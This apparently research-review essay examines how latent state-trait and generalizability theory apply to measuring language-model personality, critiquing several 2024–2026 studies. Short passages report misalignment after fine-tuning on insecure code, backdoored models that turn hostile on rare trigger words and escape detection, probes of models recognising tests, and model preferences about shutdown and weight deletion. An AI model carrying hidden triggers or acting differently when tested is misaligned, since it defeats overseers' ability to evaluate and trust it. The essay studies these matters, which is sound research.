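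Using the same context on every occasion would raise the share to 100%, because the interaction would also recur every time. Geiser, Litson and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing person, situation and person × situation interaction effects*, note that conventional latent state-trait models assume that traits generalise perfectly across situations, and a study with only one context can't check this. In Tinhof and Mayer's terms, such a study measures a trait specific to one fixed situation. Shao and colleagues repeated the same questionnaire prompt, so their results can't show how well the ranking of models would hold in other contexts.

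The choice of design matters less when situations have a smaller shared effect. In 22 samples reported by Lakey, people rated their anxiety in situations such as setting off on a long car trip or receiving a police summons. Differences between people accounted for 8% of the variance, differences between situations for 7%, and the interaction between person and situation for 17%. Leaving out the remaining variance, the trait share would be 8/32 = 25% if each person were in their own randomly chosen situation and 8/25 = 32% if everyone were in the same one.

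### What counts as the person?

Latent state-trait theory does not require the weights to be the person. In generalizability theory, researchers make the choice of what to treat as the person explicit by naming the target of measurement. In an example from *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs*, teachers fill in a questionnaire about their school. The target is the school, so differences between its teachers' answers count as a source of error, although a psychologist might find those differences more interesting than the schools.

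Suppose that context 1 is an instruction to act as a stern judge and context 2 an instruction to act as a friendly host. The same four scores then give very different results, depending on what we treat as a person:

| What counts as the person | Traits | Trait share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 7 and 5 | 1/6 |
| The persona, averaged over the models that play it | 4 and 8 | 4/6 |
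| A particular model with a particular persona | 6, 8, 2 and 8 | 6/6 |

Treating the weights as the person makes sense for comparing models or successive versions of one model. Every copy then counts as the same person. But the average may not describe any of the model's actual behaviour, as with Model B, which has a trait of 5 but scores either 2 or 8.

Philosophers asking what in a language model could have a mind have raised a similar objection. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, one of his reasons is that a model behaves too differently across contexts to have a coherent character. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes a self of this kind as coming into existence when a conversation begins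 and lying dormant between messages.

If every conversation is a separate person, opening a new one doesn't give a researcher a second measurement of the same person. The researcher would have to take repeated measurements at different points in one conversation. A lasting difference between two conversations with the same model would then be a difference in traits.

Someone choosing a chatbot for a company would naturally treat the weights and a fixed system prompt as one unit, since customers will use them together. Perrier and Bennett define an agent in roughly this way, as the combination of its prompt, weights and outputs. Any effect of the system prompt then belongs to the trait, so the company could change the trait by editing a sentence of that prompt. The rest of the context is the situation.

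Suppose that after a hostile conversation, model A saves a note to memory that lowers its expected score in every later conversation by 1 point. It now scores 5 in context 1 and 7 in context 2, so its average falls from 7 to 6. The trait has changed if the person is an agent that includes its memory. But if the person is the weights, the note is part of the situation, and its effect carries over from one occasion to the next.

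The agent is closer to the revised theory's "person-at-time-t", whose experiences can alter how they react later. *On the Definition of Latent-State-Trait Models With Autoregressive Effects* bases its model on the idea that situations can change people's dispositions. Two agents could start with identical weights and have different traits after a few months with different users. Bare weights also have a past, but it consists only of their training.

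Finally, the person can be a persona, as in the simulated populations of Harry and Feng. In their equations, the language model is only the function that turns a person's attributes and the situation into behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues used prompt combinations as simulated respondents in much the same way. Within one model, all such respondents share the same weights, so any stable differences between them come from the context, which is the reverse of the proposed mapping. Experiments are needed to establish whether a persona prompt produces a stable disposition.

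The purpose of the measurement has to determine what counts as the person. A developer deciding whether to release new weights and a hospital deciding whether to keep its chatbot need to generalise over different things. Asking the model what it is won't settle the question, because training can change its answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five conceptions of what "I" refers to, including the weights, the single instance and the whole family of related models.

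Some of the context, such as the wording of the questions and the labels of the answer options, is part of the method and belongs to neither the person nor the situation. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small models personality questionnaires with different but equivalent versions of the instructions, items, option labels and persona descriptions. In most of the models, changing the instructions or the labels shifted the answers more than rephrasing the persona or the item did. If the whole context counted as the state, changing only the labels would count as a change of state.

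### A weaker mapping

The best way to defend the original idea is to replace the claim that the weights are the trait with the claim that they determine how a model responds to every context. With the weights fixed, the expected score τ(w, c) depends only on c, and the set of these scores across all contexts is the model's response profile. Model A's profile is 6 in context 1 and 8 in context 2, and model B's is 2 and 8.

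This avoids the problem of traits changing with use. When context 2 went from half of all conversations to 90%, the traits changed but the profiles didn't. We can calculate the trait and every state residual from a profile and the frequency of each context. The context still has a role similar to the one in the original proposal, because it selects which part of the profile we see.

Some psychologists describe people in a similar way. Lakey, for example, holds that people differ partly in their pattern of reactions to the same situations, so one person may dread speeches and another funerals. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, apply this kind of framework to language models, and *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) looks for consistent links between situation and behaviour in models' answers to questions on 30 topics. The idea may suit models better than people,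 since a conversation doesn't change the weights.

My main reservation is that the weaker mapping is true of almost any program. A spam filter also has fixed parameters that determine how it responds to every email, but few people would say it has a personality. We also can't learn from the mapping how much models differ, which depends partly on which models a study includes. And nobody could write out a language model's whole profile, because there are far too many possible contexts.

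The idea is more informative if something much shorter than the full profile predicts a model's responses in many contexts. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They identified internal features related to personality traits, and strengthening or weakening these features shifted behaviour in the expected directions across a separate, varied set of situations.

Changes to the weights can have similarly broad effects. Beckmann and Butlin discuss an experiment in which researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as violent recommendations, to half of the evaluation questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Beckmann and Butlin attribute the effect to internal directions that influence behaviour in nearly all contexts. Such directions are closer to what people usually mean by a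 trait than an average score is.

But training can also change a profile in only a few contexts. Beckmann and Butlin mention models that switch to "evil" behaviour when they encounter certain trigger words. If two models both score 8 in every ordinary context, but one scores 0 after a trigger that appears in one conversation in a million, their traits differ by less than a hundred-thousandth of a point. A researcher who didn't know the trigger would almost certainly conclude that their profiles were the same.

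## What must a study measure to tell a state from noise?

Suppose a model rates its warmth at 4 in a fresh conversation and at 3 after an insult. The insult may have lowered its expected score, or the difference may come from random sampling. Twenty more runs from each context would probably show which, for one model and one insult. They wouldn't show whether other insults have the same effect, whether other models respond the same way, or whether the drop depends on the questionnaire's wording. To find that out, a researcher has to vary the models, contexts and questionnaire items in the same study.

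### A design for language models

In a crossed design, the researcher tests every model in every context. The contexts might be a coding task, a hostile exchange, a request for comfort and several dozen others. The researcher holds several separate conversations for each combination of model and context. After each one, the model answers two parallel question sets, such as the odd-numbered and even-numbered items of a warmth questionnaire.

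This gives many pairs of scores, which have different things in common. Here is an invented example in which the scores have a total variance of 1:

| What two scores share | Covariance | Where the covariance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 0.30 | Model |
| Only the context | 0.20 | Context |
| Model and question set | 0.40 | Model and method |
| Model and context | 0.65 | Model, context and their interaction |
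| Model, context and conversation | 0.70 | The same, plus the conversation |
| Everything (a score with itself) | 1.00 | All of these and error |

The model variance is 0.30, the covariance of scores that share only the model. Likewise, the context variance is 0.20, the covariance of scores that share only the context. Two separate conversations with one model in one context covary at 0.65. The model and the context account for 0.50 of that, and the other 0.15 is the model-by-context interaction. Scores from a single conversation covary by another 0.05 because of chance events in that conversation, such as an irritable first reply. The method effect of a question set is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, which leaves 0.20 for error.

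The trait variance is then 0.30, and the state residual variance is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. The 0.05 for the conversation counts as either state or error, depending on whether the situation includes the model's own replies.

A smaller study might hold one conversation per combination of model and context and use one question set. It would find 0.40 for the model, 0.20 for the context and 0.40 left over. Only 0.15 of that 0.40 comes from the way particular models react to particular contexts, but the study could not separate this interaction from the rest. The figure for the model would be too high because it would include the method effect.

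The two question sets have to be in the same conversation, because items in separate fresh conversations share no occasion. When a person fills in a questionnaire on a bad day, the bad day can affect every answer. Nothing similar links a language model's answers when it receives each item on its own. Shao and colleagues sent every item separately, so two items from the same repeat of their questionnaires had no more in common than two items from different repeats, unless the provider changed the model in between. A latent state-trait analysis of such data should give an occasion specificity near zero, however much the model's state may vary in long conversations.

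Researchers can give separate requests a shared context by putting the same transcript before each item. This also prevents the model's earlier answers from influencing its later ones. If the model answers the odd-numbered items first and then the even-numbered ones in the same conversation, it may repeat its earlier ratings just to be consistent. The two sets of scores would then covary more within a conversation, which would look like a state. Researchers can avoid this by saving the conversation just before the questions, making two copies and putting one question set in each, whereas with people they can at best alternate the order.

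Two halves of a questionnaire both rely on self-report, so the study also needs at least one measure of behaviour, such as ratings of the model's replies to users who describe a problem.

The hardest requirement to meet is having enough models. Latent state-trait studies often use several hundred people, and there aren't several hundred unrelated language models. Many models are versions of one another or learned from much of the same text, so a sample of 30 models may provide less information than a sample of 30 people. With so few models, the variance estimates would be imprecise.

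### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a standard way to analyse crossed designs. It treats a score as one sample from all the scores that other, equally acceptable conditions would have produced. The researcher first names the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should distinguish, and then the facets, which are the conditions that vary between measurements. A "G-study" estimates how much variance comes from the object, each facet and each interaction. A "D-study" then uses these variance components to calculate how reliable an average over a given number of conditions would be.

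*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, November 2026) is a tutorial that applies the theory to language models that mark students' work. The objects of measurement are 120 short texts in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three models rate each text from 0 to 5, five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Kishore generated all the data from known variances, so the numbers illustrate the method and aren't findings about real models.

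With p for the text, q for the wording of the prompt, m for the model and e for what is left, each rating is

X = overall mean + p + q + m + pq + pm + qm + pqm + e

The one-letter terms are main effects. If one model is stricter than the others with every text, that strictness is part of m. The terms with several letters are interactions, so pm is large if the models disagree about which texts are better. The last term, e, contains the variation between runs.

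The texts accounted for 67.5% of the variance in Kishore's example. The interaction between text and model accounted for 9.5% and the variation between runs for 6.7%. When one model rated the texts five times with one wording, the agreement between runs was between 0.91 and 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent. But someone who wants to know whether another suitable model and wording would rank the texts in the same way needs a different figure, the generalizability coefficient:

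Var(p) / [Var(p) + Var(pq)/n_q + Var(pm)/n_m + Var(pqm)/(n_q × n_m) + Var(e)/(n_q × n_m × n_r)]

Here n_q, n_m and n_r are the numbers of wordings, models and runs. With one of each, the coefficient was 0.74. Using five runs raised it only to 0.78, because extra runs reduce only the last term. Four ratings spread over two wordings and two models gave 0.88.

To study the personality of models, we would make the model the object of measurement and treat contexts, question sets and conversations as facets. With the variances from the invented table, the coefficient is

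0.30 / [0.30 + 0.15/C + 0.10/Q + 0.05/(C × R) + 0.20/(C × Q × R)]

where C is the number of contexts, Q the number of question sets and R the number of conversations per context. The context variance of 0.20 doesn't appear, because all the models go through the same contexts. Suppose we can afford 20 scores per model:

| Contexts | Question sets | Conversations per context | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
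| 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.79 |

Even an unlimited number of conversations in one context would raise the coefficient only to 0.55. Repetition removes the noise, but we would still be comparing models in one context with one set of questions.

The results depend on what the researcher counts as a change of wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as variants only if the task, the answer format and the scoring, among other things, stay the same. By this standard, adding an insult before a warmth questionnaire isn't a change of wording, so the researcher should attribute its effect to the context rather than the method.

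A high coefficient doesn't show that the test measures the right thing. In the simulated ratings for his tutorial, Kishore built in a bias that made the models give longer texts more credit than human raters did. All three models had the bias under all four wordings, so the analysis counted it as real differences between texts. The tutorial also shows how little we can learn about a facet from a few examples. With only three models, the estimated variance between them was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

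Generalizability theory is simpler than latent state-trait theory in that it treats the question sets as interchangeable, whereas a latent state-trait model can allow one set to reflect the trait more strongly than another. In generalizability theory, the researcher also has to decide which components are trait and which are state, as we did with the 0.05 for the conversation.

### How close published studies come

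As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that fits a full latent state-trait model with language models as the persons. Two generalizability studies from August 2026 come closest, and both found that most of the differences between the models depended on how the models were measured.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. Hung used five question formats and asked each question five times. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted its own choice. In two others, Hung offered it points for accepting an outcome that grew steadily worse, and recorded when it stopped accepting. One of these described the outcome in numbers and the other in words. In the fifth, the model said how much of one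 outcome it would trade for another.

In Hung's study, three models gave too few usable answers, including Claude, which refused 18% of the requests. In the other five, differences between repeats accounted for 31.1% of the variance. Preferences that distinguished the models and stayed the same across formats accounted for only 2.7%, while those that changed with the format accounted for 18.6%. So about 87% of the variance specific to a model, 18.6 / (2.7 + 18.6), depended on the format.

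The five repeats let Hung check whether noise alone would produce such a result. In 200 simulated datasets where the format had no effect, the same calculation gave an average of 28% and a maximum of 44%. Doubling the repeats in the real study would raise the generalizability coefficient from 0.35 to only 0.38, but doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52.

The results depend heavily on the choice of a second method. Models' choices and their predictions of those choices ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between the choices and the points format in words was −0.29. A researcher who used only the first pair would have concluded that the measurement was nearly perfect. The results also varied by outcome. Preferences about human oversight had a coefficient of 0.89, while for four outcomes, including the deletion of the model's weights,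 Hung could not detect any stable difference between models.

These data contain no states in the sense of latent state-trait theory, because Hung sent each question in a single message and kept the deployment context the same throughout. The study can separate the effects of model, method and noise, but it can't show how a hostile conversation would affect the preferences.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a score that researchers use to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. To calculate it, they compare the model's internal activations for prompts that announce a test with those for ordinary prompts, and measure how well the difference identifies other test prompts. Noël calculated the score for four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, using 36 pairs of wordings. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance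 in the scores. The score rose with model size for one pair of wordings (correlation 0.94) and fell for another (−0.82).

The interaction between wording and model was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between test item and model. Using more test items could therefore raise the coefficient only from 0.018 to 0.021, whereas using more wordings could raise it to 0.54. The calculation doesn't sample words at random, so sampling chance can't explain a change in ranking. However, it covers only four closely related models, and a score from activations may be a poor indicator of how the models behave.

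Many other studies have only one score per combination and can't separate an interaction from noise. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), where models from several providers score the same texts, the leftover variation mixes random variation with real differences in how models interpret a text. *Brittlebench* (2026) runs each altered version of a test question only once, so it describes its estimate of the effect of prompts as an upper bound. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) crossed 16 models with prompts, rating tasks and classroom transcripts. They could estimate all the simpler interactions but couldn't separate the four-way interaction from noise.

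### The Chameleon dataset

Noise and state are also easy to confuse in studies of people. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Chameleon, a dataset for studying how much of the personality in a post belongs to the writer and how much to the situation. The researchers sampled three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different subreddit (a forum on a particular topic).

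They scored each post in two ways on 26 scales for the Big Five, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The first used SEANCE, a program that looks up words in dictionaries of emotional and social language. The second used LangExtract, a tool that had GPT-4o pick out and interpret revealing phrases. Both times, GPT-4o then read the results and filled in the questionnaires as if it had written the post.

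Harry and colleagues found a mean ICC of 0.26 with SEANCE, 0.28 with LangExtract and 0.27 with the two combined. They subtracted these figures from 1, called the result occasion specificity and concluded that 72 to 74% of the variance was state. But they had only one score per occasion from each method, so the remainder also contains measurement error. Their ICC formula includes both state and error variance in the denominator, and they note that the two were estimated jointly. They kept the 74% figure when they published the paper at a conference in July.

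In November 2026, Harry and Feng, two members of the same team, reported a much lower ICC for the same posts. They used the SEANCE scores for the Big Five and corrected for the noise that remains in an average of only three posts. The mean ICC fell to 0.013, with single traits ranging from −0.007 for neuroticism to 0.022 for conscientiousness. Differences between people therefore accounted for about 1% of the variance, rather than about a quarter.

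A short calculation can account for the earlier figure. Imagine that the scores are pure noise with a variance of 1, so the users don't differ at all. The average of three such scores has a variance of 1/3, and some users will have higher averages than others by luck. If we treat this 1/3 as the variance between people and divide it by itself plus the variance within people, we get

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

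So this way of calculating gives an ICC of 0.25 when there is nothing to find. If the true ICC is 0.013, the averages have a variance of 0.013 + 0.987/3 = 0.342, and the result is

0.342 / (0.342 + 0.987) = 0.257

This rounds to the 0.26 that Harry and colleagues reported for SEANCE.

This explanation of the 0.26 is an inference, and one detail counts against it. Harry and colleagues state that they used a one-way random effects model, whose usual estimate subtracts the noise and gives about zero in the first example. However, they also write among their limitations that "the variance of group means includes sampling error" and that their figure for the variance between people is therefore too high. This is the error in the calculation above. Their results also fit this explanation, since none of the 26 combined ICCs is below 0.25.

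Harry and colleagues argue that this makes their conclusion conservative, because the true share of variance within people must be larger than 74%. The correction does raise that share to about 99%, but only by reclassifying variance between people as variance within people. It doesn't show how much of the variance within people is state.

They considered whether that variance might be noise and argued that it wasn't, because the ICCs were similar for all 26 scales and both scoring methods. They thought noise would have produced more varied results. But if the calculation is right, noise would produce this same pattern. Every scale would have an ICC of about 0.25 with either method, and in a sample of 1,667 users chance would typically move that figure by less than 0.01.

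The differences between subreddits are better evidence that the scores contain some information about the situation. Compared with posts in a general forum, posts in r/SuicideWatch and r/depression scored higher for neuroticism, and posts in r/personalfinance scored higher for security and achievement. Both scoring methods found these differences, which purely random scores wouldn't show. But the three forums supplied only 221 of the 5,001 posts, so even large differences there would explain little of the total variance.

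The low agreement between the two scoring methods suggests that their scores contain little information about either trait or state. SEANCE and LangExtract scored the same posts, so the writer's trait and state were the same for both. Their scores on the same scale had a mean correlation of 0.06, and no scale exceeded 0.12. If we treat the two methods like the two halves of the anxiety questionnaire and assume they measure equally well, trait and state together account for about 6% of the variance, and method and error account for the other 94%.

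Harry and colleagues attribute the low correlation to calibration, meaning that the methods give different absolute values. This can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation stays the same when one method gives uniformly higher scores or spreads them more widely. They also compared the methods across the 26 scales of each post and found a much higher mean correlation of 0.71. But some scales typically get higher scores than others, whoever wrote the post. In the paper's example profiles, a cooperative and conventional user scores 5.69 for benevolence and 1.38 for gambling, and an anxious user scores 4.50 and 1.50. These profiles have a similar shape although they belong to very different people. It would be useful to know how strongly the methods correlate when each scores a different, unrelated post. If that correlation is also close to 0.71, the agreement isn't evidence that the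 methods detect anything about the individual writer.

Researchers could separate state from noise in this corpus with more data per user. Several posts by the same person in the same subreddit would show whether a reaction to that forum recurs. Scoring each post repeatedly would show how much GPT-4o's answers vary by chance.

In the paper's second experiment, Harry and colleagues gave 127 questions to GPT-4o and two smaller models, once with no profile and once with each of six psychological profiles, for a total of 2,667 responses. Adding a profile changed the meaning of a response by 20.6% on average, by an automatic measure of similarity, but which profile they added made no significant difference. They concluded that the models are "state-blind". Two answers to an identical prompt would also differ somewhat, and the experiment had no repeats, so we don't know how much of the 20.6% comes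 from the profile. The prompt in the paper's appendix also tells the model to be the person described, so the experiment tests how models play anxious people, not how they respond to them.

### Simulated Reddit users

Harry and Feng corrected the ICC because they needed a realistic target for simulated people. Companies and researchers increasingly test surveys and products on language models that act out written profiles. To test whether such simulations vary across situations as real people do, Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 play all 1,667 users in the three subreddits where each had posted.

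They compared three kinds of prompt. One contained a fixed profile, based on the user's scores for values, motivation and risk. Another added the name of the subreddit to this profile. The third had no fixed profile. Instead, a program chose an "identity state" for each user and subreddit, such as "low-key and withdrawn, not very focused on achievement or social striving". It based the choice on the group of users that the person most resembled and on how well each state suited the subreddit. These are the shares of variance between users:

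| Source of the scores | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Fixed profile | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Profile and subreddit | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Context-activated state | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.59 | −0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

The figures for real posts describe human writers, and the others describe how one model played them, so none of these numbers describes the traits of a language model. Every simulated user ran on the same weights, so the 0.91 reflects differences between the written profiles. The high share for the fixed profile isn't surprising, because the prompt didn't name the subreddit and little except random sampling could make a user's three scores differ.

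The context-activated states came closest to the real data on every trait, but their mean of 0.29 averages over large differences between traits. They matched extraversion almost exactly and were far too stable on three other traits. The negative value for neuroticism means that scores varied more within a user across three subreddits than between users.

The comparison with real people is also indirect, because GPT-4o derived their questionnaire answers from word counts in their posts, while the simulated users gave ratings themselves. Noise in scoring the posts lowers the ICC of the real users but not that of the simulated ones. This difference in measurement may explain part of the gap between the ICCs of 0.01 and 0.91.

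Harry and Feng also tested whether the simulations captured anything specific to a person. For each user and subreddit, they removed the user's average, the subreddit's average and the reaction typical of similar users, leaving only how that person departs from the pattern. The correlation between real and simulated departures was 0.026 for the fixed profile, 0.025 with the subreddit added and 0.004 for the context-activated states.

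They prove that a fixed profile can't do better than zero if neither the profile nor the choice of subreddit contains information about these departures, because the simulated answer depends only on the profile, the context and chance. The small positive values may have arisen because the profiles came from the users' own posts.

The test can't show which design is best, because it reliably detects only correlations of about 0.04 or more. The real departures are also noisy, as Harry and Feng acknowledge. If only 6% of their variance is genuine, even a perfect simulation would correlate with them at about √0.06, or 0.24.

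Harry and Feng also tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States who had rated advertisements for a clinical trial. The survey had estimated how trust in the healthcare system changed people's reactions to an advertisement about blood pressure, and all six interaction effects were negative. The simulation with fixed profiles got the direction of five effects right, but it got none right after the researchers added one sentence about the advertisement's theme. The version with context-activated states got two right, while guessing would get three right on average. The simulation had 6,632 participants, so the change from five to none is unlikely to be chance. A researcher who had tried only the first wording could easily have concluded that the simulation accurately reproduced how people react to context.

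## How stable is a model's score across fresh conversations?

The easiest way to look for a trait is to open a new conversation and ask the same questions again. If the context is identical and the provider hasn't updated the model, any change in the answers comes from random sampling. Researchers have also reordered, reworded or translated the questions, which shouldn't matter much to someone with a settled personality.

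Some of their statistics measure only whether a model gives the same answers in every run. Suppose nine models all answer three items with 5, 1 and 4 in every run. Each model is perfectly consistent, but the trait variance is zero because the models don't differ. A trait component requires differences between models that are large compared with the variation within each one.

### New runs of the same questionnaire

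Early tests gave mixed results. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024) reports giving GPT-3 a battery of 21 scales twice in December 2022, five days apart, and later repeating this with six models available in June 2024. The researchers told the models to pretend to be human and calculated an ICC for each scale across its items. On the five scales of a Big Five questionnaire, the ICCs were between 0.83 and 0.96 for Llama 3 and between 0.76 and 0.97 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4, they were zero or close to zero on four of the five scales.

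The units in this ICC are the items of a scale, whereas the units in the studies of people were the people. The ICC is high if a model agrees with some items, disagrees with others, and gives the same answers in a fresh conversation. It doesn't measure how the model compares with other models.

The ICC can also be low for a model that hardly changes its answers. If a model answers a four-item scale with 5, 5, 5 and 5 the first time and 5, 5, 5 and 4 the second time, three of the four answers match, but the ICC is zero because the first run had no differences between items for the second run to reproduce. GPT-3 and Mixtral each gave the same answer to all seven items about public self-consciousness on both occasions, which leaves the ICC undefined even though the answers repeated perfectly.

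Newer models give similar answers when a questionnaire is repeated. Shao and colleagues gave their seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2, five times in each language. For each model and language, they calculated an item ICC and the average correlation between pairs of runs. Both were high for most of the models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 was less consistent.

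The calculation probably makes the models look a little more consistent than they were. It leaves out every item for which a model failed to give a valid answer in at least one of the five runs, and the model may well have been least consistent on those items.

Shao and colleagues also found that two runs of one model gave much more similar profiles than runs of two different models. They then trained classifiers on four of the runs and had them identify which model had produced each profile in the fifth. The classifiers were right 81 to 83% of the time using the ratings, compared with 11% for guessing. Given only which items had no valid answer, they were right 67 to 78% of the time, so a model's pattern of missing answers is also fairly stable. The best result using both kinds of information was about 84%.

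This is evidence of stable differences between models, but it doesn't give their share of the variance, because a classifier can succeed by combining many small differences. Shao and colleagues found reliable differences between models on 19 of 20 scales, and they report an effect size for the model on each scale. That effect size compares the variance between models only with the variation between runs. It leaves out the effect of language and how that effect differs between models, so it is larger than the model's share of the total variance.

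Different weights didn't always produce different profiles. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same scores on most scales, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller version, Flash-Lite, had clearly different scores.

### Scattered answers and steady averages

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, sending one item per request at a temperature of 1.0. Thirty-five items appeared twice. A model's two answers to the same item were identical in 70.5% of cases, and the pooled correlation between first and second answers was 0.55. But when the researchers averaged each model's answers over the 35 items, the first and second averages correlated at 0.915 across the 50 models.

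Both correlations describe the same data, but averaging over 35 answers cancels most of the chance errors. The average still reflects any general difference between models, including a tendency to choose high ratings.

Model averages can agree even more closely across runs. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.965 or more, and notes that these measure only how consistently those 25 models generate answers. Someone ranking models can rely on such averages, but 70.5% and 0.55 are a better guide to the single answer a user gets by asking one question in one conversation.

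### A new order or a new wording

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, reports results that seem to contradict those of Shao and colleagues. The researchers gave more than two dozen models, most with publicly available weights, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In the main experiment, each model answered the items one by one in a single conversation, and the researchers repeated this with 250 random item orders. They set the temperature to 0 to keep sampling noise low.

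For each item, they calculated the standard deviation of the answers across the 250 orders. It fell as models got larger, but was still above 0.3 on the five-point scale in models with more than 400 billion weights. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3.

A spread of this size is compatible with a high item ICC. Suppose a model's typical answers to different items have a standard deviation of 1, because it agrees with some items and disagrees with others. If its answers to any one item have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.92. Tosato and colleagues would call this model unstable, while Shao and colleagues would call it reliable.

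Changing the item order affects a trait score less than it affects a single item. The Big Five Inventory averages about nine items per trait, so if the changes in different items are unrelated, a standard deviation of 0.3 per item becomes 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 for the trait score. The trait score would vary more if a new order moved several items in the same direction, which is plausible when they share a conversation.

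Item order can affect scores only because the earlier questions and answers are in the context. This experiment therefore varied the context slightly, and the models were partly reacting to their own earlier answers. Shao and colleagues removed this source of variation by sending each item in its own conversation.

Tosato and colleagues tested how earlier answers affect later ones by giving models 100 paraphrases of each item, with and without the conversation history. With the history, answers varied more in the 19 models below 50 billion weights and less in the four larger ones. The larger models may be using their earlier answers to stay consistent. If so, part of their stability comes from the transcript and would be lost in a fresh conversation.

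Paraphrasing made the four larger models more variable than reordering did, but it had no reliable effect on the smaller ones. Four models are too few to show that size caused this difference.

Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering also made models' answers less consistent. Tosato and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off, or with different amounts of it, using a temperature of 0.6 for this test. Answers varied more with reasoning in every group of models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. In most of the models whose probabilities they could see, each answer also became more certain.

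These two results fit together if the chance variation occurs mainly in the reasoning. A model may argue for agreeing in one run and for disagreeing in another, and either argument then makes the final answer nearly certain. Shao and colleagues did not switch on any additional reasoning mode, so the same models might be less consistent in products that use one.

Tosato and colleagues tested whether the instability came from items that make little sense for a language model. They rewrote the items, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied about as much as before.

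They conclude that current models may lack "the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". Their data don't support such a strong claim. They measured how much each model varies but didn't compare this with the differences between models. If one model averages 4.5 for agreeableness and another 3.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 would hardly affect their ranking. The greater stability of the large models may be partly an artefact of the rating scale, as the researchers acknowledge. These models gave more extreme answers, and a score that is already at 5 can only move down.

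Shao and colleagues made a much smaller change, replacing "decide how accurately it describes you" with "indicate how accurately it describes you" and altering a few other phrases in the instructions. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little, but those of some other models changed more, in some cases mainly in one language. Scores on the moral foundations questionnaire changed the most, while those on the social dominance and sadistic impulses scales were comparatively stable.

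Some of the variation between prompts is systematic, since a prompt can have the same effect each time a researcher uses it. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models reported their attitudes toward a task in separate sessions, under conditions that included an empty system prompt, one that asked the model to be helpful and one that contained instructions. Across matched conditions, the reports from different sessions correlated at 0.33 to 0.62. The researchers attribute this to the prompts, which changed the attitudes in similar ways each time. A latent state-trait analysis should count such an effect as method or state, depending on what the prompt changes, and count only the unrepeatable remainder as error.

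### Another language

In Shao and colleagues' study, switching between Chinese and English changed the models' scores more than repeating the test in one language did. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on authority, loyalty, purity and dominance, and lower on fairness, agreeableness and openness. GPT-5.4's profile shifted least, while DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and the two Gemini models shifted more.

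Much of what distinguishes the models still carried over between languages. A classifier trained only on English answers could identify which model wrote a set of Chinese answers with up to 78% accuracy. Training on Chinese answers and testing on English ones gave up to 73%.

The models also left more items without a valid answer in English (17%) than in Chinese (9%). For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34% and 6%. The researchers averaged only the valid answers, so a model's score on a scale may be based on different items in each language.

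It is hard to tell whether these shifts are states or method effects. Chinese might act as a situation, perhaps because the model associates the language with different social norms. But translation may also have slightly changed an item's meaning, which would make the shift a method effect. Several independent translations of each item would help separate the two explanations.

### How much of the variance lies between models?

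Kishore points out that agreement between runs of one prompt generalises only to that prompt and model. Estimating the share of score variance that comes from differences between models therefore requires a crossed design, in which each model answers every prompt several times.

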